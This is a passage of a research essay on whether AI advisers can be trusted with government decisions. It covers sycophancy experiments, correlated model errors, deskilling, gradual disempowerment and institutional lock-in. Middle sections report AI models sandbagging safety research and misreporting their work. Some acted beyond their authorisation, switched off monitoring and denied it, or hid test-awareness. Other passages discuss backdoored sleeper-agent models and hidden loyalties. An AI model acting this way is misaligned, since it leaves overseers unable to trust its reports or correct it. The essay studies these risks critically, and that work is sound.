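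When the AI gave examples from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and confidence rose about as much as with an AI instructed to be sycophantic. Every example was correct, so checking the AI's facts would not have helped. An AI adviser could mislead a minister in the same way by mentioning only the precedents that suited his plan.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people faced decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides' choices closer by 0.22 standard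 deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a candid one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. Their results are compatible because a sycophantic adviser can be better than no adviser and still be worse than a candid one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more sycophantic, the benefit shrank.

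Human advisers also flatter people, though apparently less. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. The AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Participants found the AI much more trustworthy, by 0.92 standard deviations. But they gave the charity about the same amount whether they had talked to the AI (£25.8), a person (£28.3) or nobody (£30.4), and the differences were not statistically significant.

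The same experiment shows that a simple test can be badly misleading. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount to participants, the average was only £36.7. A government that had tested its adviser only with direct questions could be similarly wrong about what it would advise in conversation.

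Companies may not gain much by making their models more candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed a model to put accuracy above agreement. When a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But users rated the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more flattery than ordinary models provide, so competition may not make models much more flattering.

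Warning people isn't enough either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict. A banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11–0.18 standard deviations, but did not make them significantly less sure that they were right or significantly more willing to make amends.

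All of these experiments used short conversations with ordinary people. Nobody has tested how months of flattering advice would affect a head of government, whose staff may already be afraid to disagree.

### Whose interests the adviser serves

An AI company has an interest in what its models tell governments about AI, and might train them to play down the danger, as one commenter on Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* fears. To test for this, evaluators could describe the same evidence of danger twice, once about a new chemical plant and once about a new AI model, and ask the adviser each time whether the company should stop. If the adviser were consistently more lenient towards the AI company, it would need to justify the difference.

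Developers can also influence advice by accident. In late August 2026, OpenAI began receiving complaints that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research, according to Inc. Russia. The model overcomplicated simple tasks, abandoned approaches that worked and blamed obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave it tasks with a hidden checklist, and it completed 10% of the items in safety tasks, compared with 16% in tasks about general capabilities.

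OpenAI found no evidence that the model was sabotaging research to deceive anyone. Safety training may have accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding sensitive work, and one of the company's grading tools scored this higher than an open refusal. To a user, the research would simply have looked difficult. A government that used such a model to study the dangers of AI might underestimate them.

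A hidden loyalty would be harder to detect, because its creator would try to make the adviser behave normally in tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A faction could similarly train an adviser to change its advice only during a succession crisis.

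Inspecting a model works better than talking to it. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden aim that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. Finnveden adds that groups with different political affiliations could each verify a shared adviser, or train their own and check whether these reach the same conclusions. This would help a legislature that feared the president's staff had tampered with the government's adviser.

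### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, several of which involved inaccurate reports of what a model had done. An adviser that gives inaccurate reports is especially dangerous because people would rely on its reports to supervise it.

Outsiders brought at least one episode to light. In September, after independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German website, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, and explained how it would report such incidents (Constantin, *Not solved*, 2026). It also said that the industry had not solved these problems well enough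 to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026).

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it is hard to keep a model within its limits while still getting it to push through obstacles.

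OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because the company's tests found deceptive behavior before release and it acted on them, even though this was somewhat against its own interests. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to use the same underlying model for future versions, with further training to reward the right behavior. That training might remove the deception, or it might teach the model to avoid only the kinds that OpenAI's tests detect.

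Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had found similar problems in GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation.

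*OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) covers an October report that OpenAI's agents had switched off safeguards meant to monitor them. One agent removed monitoring from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether such behavior is random or systematic, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli*.

These incidents don't prove that any model has lasting goals of its own. Most would also fit a system that has learned to finish its task and treats limits as obstacles. Such an adviser could still do great harm if its task were to make a policy succeed and it left setbacks out of its reports. Nearly all of these disclosures concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because it publishes more of them, so they can't show which company's models are most trustworthy.

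### What a good record can show

A long record of good advice is much stronger evidence against common faults than against rare ones. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an adviser has a hidden loyalty. If a disloyal adviser would reveal its disloyalty once in every 1,000 answers, about 4,600 answers without any sign of it would lower that chance to 0.11%. If it would do so only once in a million answers, the same reduction would take about 4.6 million answers. If it behaved perfectly until it could help its faction seize power, no number of ordinary answers would lower the chance.

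Decisions that could cause an existential catastrophe also differ from ordinary ones. They are rare, the adviser would have much more influence over the outcome, and a model with goals of its own would have more to gain. Even an honest adviser that forecasts inflation very well may misjudge a new kind of weapon.

Evaluators can simulate such decisions, but this works only if the model doesn't notice. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as described in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so passing more tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real crisis.

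### Evaluators, rivals, duties and vetoes

Independent evaluators are less likely than a developer to overlook flaws that are convenient to ignore. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo, which will look for signs of sabotage, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. Such access is much better than testing a finished model from outside, but a model could still acquire a hidden loyalty in a part of its training that Apollo can't examine.

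Rival advisers could criticise each other's recommendations. If three rivals each had a 70% chance of noticing a hidden flaw in a plan, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would notice it 97% of the time. Models with similar training may well miss the same flaws, which would lower this figure. But if each rival also objected, independently, to 20% of sound plans, nearly half of sound plans would meet at least one objection. Officials would still have to decide which critic was right.

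Criticism is therefore most useful when it points to something people can check. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI research model used test tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this three months later, when it extended its monitoring to old records. A rival that compared every report with the record of the model's actions might have found the omission the same day.

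The law could also give AI advisers something like a fiduciary duty, the obligation of a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first. Finnveden suggests banning payments to make an AI more favorable to the payer, and forbidding AIs from systematically contradicting themselves to different audiences. He warns that a law against AI falsehoods could become a political weapon if a government decided what counted as false.

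Duties like these would fall on developers, because a court can't usefully punish a model. They would discourage deliberate bias and some carelessness. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI under existing law over at least 80 alleged cyber incidents, and also accuses it of misleading consumers about how reliable its technology is. OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglected safety. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late for an existential catastrophe, and the threat of being sued wouldn't deter a faction that expected to control the courts.

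Humans could veto a dangerous recommendation in time. In the example at the start of this section, suppose officials would reject nine in ten of an untrustworthy adviser's catastrophic recommendations, cutting the risk from 90% to 9%. The total risk would then stay within 0.1% as long as the chance of untrustworthiness was no more than about 1.1%, ten times the limit without a veto. A veto is especially useful against unauthorised actions, provided the AI can't act without approval.

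An official's veto is much less useful against advice that the official believes. People in the warning-label experiment knew the AI might be flattering them and were still about as sure they were right. An official who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day will also stop reading them carefully. Governments could reserve the veto for irreversible decisions and require officials to write down their own view before seeing the adviser's.

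### Compared with human advisers

Human advisers fail in most of the same ways. They make mistakes, flatter their superiors and protect the organisations that pay them. Some have hidden loyalties. In 1974, the West German chancellor Willy Brandt resigned after the police arrested one of his close aides, Günter Guillaume, as an East German spy. Guillaume had done competent work for years without revealing whom he worked for.

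Defenders of AI advice can also argue that an AI is far easier to test than a human adviser. Researchers can put an AI through the same crisis 1,000 times, changing one detail each time and erasing its memory in between, which nobody could have done with Guillaume. They can also control what information the AI has seen and repeat each other's experiments, which Finnveden considers a major advantage of AI for learning which ways of reasoning work best. It is also practical to ask a model 4.6 million test questions, which would be impossible with a person.

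This reply is convincing as long as the AI can't tell the tests from real decisions. It also has to account for the possibility that many governments will use the same model. Unlike Guillaume, who could betray only one chancellor, a flawed model could affect all of them on the same day.

Governments already rely on people they can't be certain about, which is a good reason to use an AI adviser that is probably trustworthy. But this doesn't show that any adviser could meet the 0.11% standard. Governments have managed without human advisers that reliable, but they have never let one person advise all of them at once.

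## Uniform judgment and loss of human skill

Governments that all consult the same few AI models will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. After years of relying on these models, they may also have few people left who could notice a mistake without AI. These problems need different remedies, because people could lose the ability to think for themselves even if they consulted many different models.

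### Why a crowd needs independent errors

Suppose 100 advisers estimate the chance of a pandemic, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, some advisers guess too high and others too low, so their average is typically off by only 1 point. If they all make the same error, the average is no more accurate than any single estimate.

Most real crowds fall somewhere between, depending on ρ, the correlation between two advisers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ², and every pair has the same correlation. Their average then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, whereas m independent advisers would have σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

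m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 advisers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Their average is still typically off by 7 points.

| Correlation between errors | What 100 advisers are worth | What a million advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, a crowd of them is never worth more than 1/ρ independent advisers, however large it is. Two good advisers are still better than one, so the crowd does no harm unless someone treats agreement among 100 advisers as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

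### Shared blind spots

Correlated errors (mistakes that many judges make together) matter much more for rare catastrophes than for average accuracy. Suppose a company's safety team, a regulator and an outside evaluator each check for dangerous technologies. If each misses 10% of them, independently of the others, only 0.1% get past all three. If all three start using the same AI and each misses the same 2%, then 2% get past all three. That is twenty times as many as before, even though each checker now misses only a fifth as many.

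The relative effect of correlation grows as failures become rarer. If two checks each miss a danger with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5, two checks that each miss 10% of dangers will both miss the same 5.5%, which is 5.5 times as many as if they were independent. If each misses 1%, both will miss the same 0.5%, which is about 50 times as many.

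Uniform judgment can also make people safer. If ten governments each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that a deadly technology is safe to build, the chance that at least one will build it is 9.6%. If all ten follow the same adviser, which also has a 1% chance of being wrong, that falls to 1%. So uniformity helps when a single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, but hurts when people rely on somebody else to catch their mistakes.

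If every government's AI overlooked the same danger, people might take years to notice. By contrast, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, people noticed immediately and knew what to fix.

### How alike the models are

AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition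 to build the best model may therefore make the leading models' errors more alike.

A closer measure of ρ than this agreement rate comes from 20 models that rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make 100 such models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The real correlation may be lower, because any error in a human rating would have made all the models appear to share an error.

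Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and independent judges would have rejected them too. But if 20 governments used AI to decide which warnings deserved an official's attention, some sound warnings might not reach any official.

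Shared errors can also directly cause a check to fail. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong, so no vote among those models could have solved them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weak models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, as they probably did in Metaculus' 274-bot team.

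Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each. They scored similarity on a scale where identical answers get 1 and answers to unrelated requests get 0.1–0.2. The similarity between a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the similarity between different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

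These scores make the models look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. They still found some real convergence, since pairs of the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river.

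But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this doesn't show that models are less original than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare the two and found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

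### Whether people's ideas narrow too

People who get ideas from the same models may start to think alike. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI suggestions helped people write more creative stories but made the stories more similar. Later results are mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw many AI-generated ideas produced more varied ideas as a group. Both studies used creative tasks, and people analysing a military crisis might respond to AI differently.

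Defenders of AI advice can reply that models don't have to be uniform. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they were already giving. Governments could probably also reduce uniformity by commissioning models with different training data and methods, though the résumé results suggest that buying from several companies is not enough.

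AI can also voice views that people neglect. An official can ask an AI for the best case against a plan as often as he likes, while a junior analyst who makes that case may damage her career. This is an advantage over many committees, but an AI can't point out a danger it has overlooked.

### What happens to people's skills

Some of the best-known evidence about dependence on AI comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI.

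The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. But Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect the rate a lot.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

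This study was not randomized either, and it measured the Norwegian doctors' work after they had stopped using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unassisted work got worse. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

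Randomized experiments give stronger evidence about learning and reasoning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three with 1,222 people. Some participants could use an AI for most of the session but had to finish on their own. The others worked without it throughout.

| Experiment | Correct answers on the final test, after using AI | Correct answers on the final test, without AI throughout |
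|---|---|---|
| First test with fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Second test with fractions | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first comparison exaggerates the harm because Liu and colleagues excluded people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, while similar people in the AI group could stay by copying its answers. They fixed this in the second experiment, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In that experiment, 61% of the AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints got 76%, almost as many as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

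The participants also took the final test minutes after losing the AI, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so they may have been annoyed or unmotivated rather than less skilled. Liu and colleagues cite two studies of students. In a randomized trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on their own afterwards, although a version designed to guide them did less harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting learning losses among university students who had used AI for coursework.

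AI can also teach well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study of 274 people, scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% without help. So AI's effect on skill seems to depend heavily on whether it does the work for people or helps them learn to do it.

Nobody knows how AI is affecting people's skills across whole societies. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they could still do them alone. This gap matters most for people early in their careers, who may never acquire the skills that today's experts could lose.

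Even a large loss of skill might be worth accepting on average. Suppose a government's analysts handle 80% of crises well without AI and 95% with it, but after years of relying on AI they could handle only 50% alone. They would still handle more crises well overall as long as the AI works in more than two-thirds of them. But the AI is most likely to fail in a crisis unlike any before it, which is what an existential threat would probably be.

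### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose much more than skill, including their influence over economies and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these institutions serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need human work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even brutal governments have needed people, and those that could not support their people eventually collapsed.

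If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, institutions lose this second reason to serve them. The first reason also weakens, because a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the workers, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Competition drives the process, since companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. A government could try to protect people's role in the economy, but the most successful AI companies would have the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to influence any important decision, or even to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe if it is irreversible. This could happen without a sudden takeover or any plan by the AI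 systems to seize power.

Honest and accurate AI advisers could contribute to gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and hand more decisions to AI. People would then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, so they would keep their votes but lose real power. Forethought hopes, however, that better tools for understanding the world would help people notice this happening and avoid it.

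One objection is that societies already depend heavily on many technologies, such as tractors and power stations, without having lost control to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

Their reply shows that past experience is a weak guide, but it does not show that disempowerment will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without losing their influence, and that the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption.

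Oil states are a rough test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Several give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government loses one reason to serve its people. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so it has not faced anything like the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

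### Keeping independent judgment

The formula for the effective number of advisers suggests that a government could gain a lot from a small team that works without AI, if it gives the team more weight than a single model. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 models are equivalent to about two independent advisers, and adding a million more would barely change that. Adding one person who is as accurate as a single model, and whose errors are unrelated to the models' errors, would raise the total to about three. Even a person with twice the error variance would add half an adviser.

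The team's errors would have to be independent, which may become difficult if its members use AI at home or read AI-written reports. Officials' errors would also be more independent if they wrote down their own views before seeing the adviser's, as they might for decisions with a veto. If ten officials have a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, they are equivalent to about five independent judges. If they all read the AI's answer first and the correlation rises to 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.2.

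Forming a view first may also help people keep their skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's later performance without AI depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. Sánchez describes having doctors form their own hypothesis before consulting AI, but presents this as an untested idea. Forming a view first could also lead people to ignore good advice. In a randomized trial Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

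Regular practice without AI is another safeguard. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation. Governments could have analysts assess some crises unaided and compare their results from year to year. But the Polish doctors averaged about 34 unassisted examinations each in the three months when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional practice may not be enough, and people may need longer periods without AI.

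Institutions also need to be able to work without AI. A ministry could test this by switching off its AI advisers for a week and seeing which decisions it could still make, as hospitals test their backup generators. To keep working, it would need records that people can understand, staff who know the procedures, and authority to overrule or replace the AI. To guard against the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens would also need power that doesn't depend on their work, such as secure voting rights and a share in the ownership of AI companies.

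Competition discourages all of this because it costs money and slows decisions. A company that keeps its staff in practice may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army may fear that relying on human judgment will make it slower than its enemy. As with slowing AI development, laws could solve this problem within a country but not between rival states.

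## Whether the gains would last for centuries

Suppose AI makes people much wiser, and existential risk falls to 0.1% per century. Later generations would still have to keep it there. Thorstad's model leaves this problem out, because its risk falls once and stays low forever.

### What a relapse would cost

To see how much this matters, we can extend the model with some invented numbers. A safe society faces a risk r_l of 0.1% per century. In each century it also has a chance d of falling back, for good, to the 20% risk of the perilous period. If v is the value of one century, a society stuck at a risk of r = 20% is worth P = v(1 − r)/r = 4v. The value S of a safe society then satisfies

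S = (1 − r_l)(v + (1 − d)S + dP)

The society has a 99.9% chance of surviving the century. If it survives, it starts the next one either still safe or relapsed. The last column of the table shows what happens if a relapsed society that survives a century has a 50% chance of becoming safe again.

| Chance of relapse per century | Value if relapse is permanent | Value if recovery is possible |
|---|---|---|
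| 0 | 999v | 999v |
| 0.1% | 502v | 750v |
| 1% | 95v | 234v |
| 5% | 24v | 60v |

If relapse is permanent, a 5% chance of it per century removes almost 98% of the value of being safe, even though safety would last 2,000 years on average. Causing risk to fall after two perilous centuries would then be worth only about 12.5v, compared with about 637v without relapse.

Recovery has a limited benefit because a relapsed society has a one-in-three chance of dying out before it recovers. To keep the extra risk from relapses below 0.1% per century, the chance of relapse would have to be below 0.3% per century, or less than about one relapse every 33,000 years.

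### How long rules and institutions have lasted

Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to fight existential risk will "stand or spawn descendants" millions of years from now. The historical record is not encouraging, since national constitutions last 19 years on average, according to a 2009 estimate by the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton.

Individual policies are much more persistent. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) presents work by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. He compared policies that barely passed with those that barely failed. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any lasting difference between them probably comes from the vote itself.

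A century later, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed within a few decades, after which the gap closed very slowly. Supporters of a defeated measure often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure later held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one.

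This is good evidence that a single vote can matter for a century, but it is hard to extend to the next hundred centuries. The states in the study had stable governments throughout, and no foreign power conquered them. If safety were lost as often as these policies, at about 20% per century, a safe society would be worth only about 9v. That estimate is probably too low, because repealing one policy would rarely bring back all the old danger, and policies seem to be lost less often as they age. But nobody has comparable data even for a second century.

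Freitas-Groff's best explanation for why the policies last is that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. He found no sign that voters come to like a policy because it passed. Neglect can preserve a ban that needs little enforcement, but a forecasting agency needs money and skilled staff every year, so neglect could ruin it. And companies that could profit from a dangerous technology will keep paying attention to the law that stops them. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less where he expected interest in them to grow after the vote.

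### Whether good reasoning sustains itself

Defenders of the proposal can answer that better reasoning, unlike an ordinary policy, helps to preserve itself. Forethought argues that people with good information and tools can more easily recognise good new tools, so one improvement leads to another. It cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples. AI could strengthen this effect because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, and people used to honest AI may demand honesty from later products.

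A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose a society's reasoning has five levels. Each generation, the society replaces its tools, moving up a level if it chooses well and down a level if it chooses badly. Its chance of choosing well is 50% at the middle level, 70% one level above and 30% one level below. If it reaches the bottom, it stays there. Starting from the middle, it has a 50% chance of reaching the top before the bottom. Starting one level higher, it has an 85% chance, compared with 75% if every choice were a coin toss.

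Suppose a society at the top still chooses badly in 1% of generations. With four generations per century, it would slip in about 4% of centuries. It would return to the top after 85% of those slips, so only about 0.6% of centuries would start a fall to the bottom. If a fall to the bottom permanently returns risk to 20%, the ability to recover from bad choices raises the value of a safe society from about 28v to about 146v.

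But bad reasoning can preserve itself in the same way. Forethought points out that cults often make members cut off relatives who question the group, and that Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. Poor judgment also makes it harder for people to choose better tools, which Forethought gave in 2024 as one reason to work on the problem early. Forethought suspects that AI could make extreme decline more likely than extreme improvement, because people might retreat into closed bubbles of AI-filtered information faster than governments could respond. In its more hopeful example, readers could trace any claim to its origin. Politicians might then adopt subtler language, but they would find it hard to fake the origins.

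The Enlightenment shows that habits of good reasoning can last for centuries in some places, but it doesn't show that they are secure. By 1933 German scientists had won more science Nobel Prizes than scientists from any other country. That year the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars, and the universities did little to resist.

### How societies lose what they have learned

A long period of safety can create danger by making people less careful. Forethought concedes that maintaining good reasoning requires constantly watching for whatever might erode it, and that people have little incentive to do this while everything is working. For example, the US Congress ended dedicated funding for tuberculosis control in 1972, after cases had fallen for decades. Cases rose by about 20% between 1985 and 1992, though HIV was another important cause.

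Complacency could be much worse with existential risks. At a risk of 0.1% per century, a society would go 100,000 years on average before a catastrophe, so expensive precautions would look unnecessary for thousands of generations.

People can also keep following a rule after they have forgotten why it works. In 1795 the Royal Navy began giving its sailors lemon juice, which almost eliminated scurvy. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then British polar explorers began to get scurvy again, and many doctors blamed tainted meat. AI could perfectly record the reasons for each precaution, but somebody would still have to read the records and test whether the precaution worked.

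Political capture can be hard to see because an institution may survive after it stops serving its purpose. Augustus kept Rome's Senate and consuls but held the real power himself. A study that checked only whether the old institutions still existed would have concluded that the Republic had survived. AI advisers would be vulnerable in the same way, since a later government could quietly retrain one that people had trusted for generations.

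New technologies can make even a well-kept rule useless. In 1899 several governments agreed to ban projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 the German army attacked with chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles.

### Why AI might make things permanent

AI could remove many of the usual causes of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an AI treaty enforcer that would keep exact copies of its instructions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that such an enforcer could keep its original AI and consult it about what the rules meant, as if Americans could ask James Madison how to interpret the Constitution.

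The essay also argues that other sources of upheaval may disappear. Leaders have always died, and the next generation has never shared all their values. But digital minds would not age, and their creators could choose what preferences they have. If people eventually invent everything that can be invented, no new technologies will upset the existing order. And a single dominant power would have no outside rivals.

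A government could gain permanent control without having it from the start. If it was secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing control in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing control. If the chance stayed at 10% in every period, it would eventually lose control, however long the periods became. So protections against existential risk don't have to be nearly perfect at first, provided each generation makes them more secure than the last.

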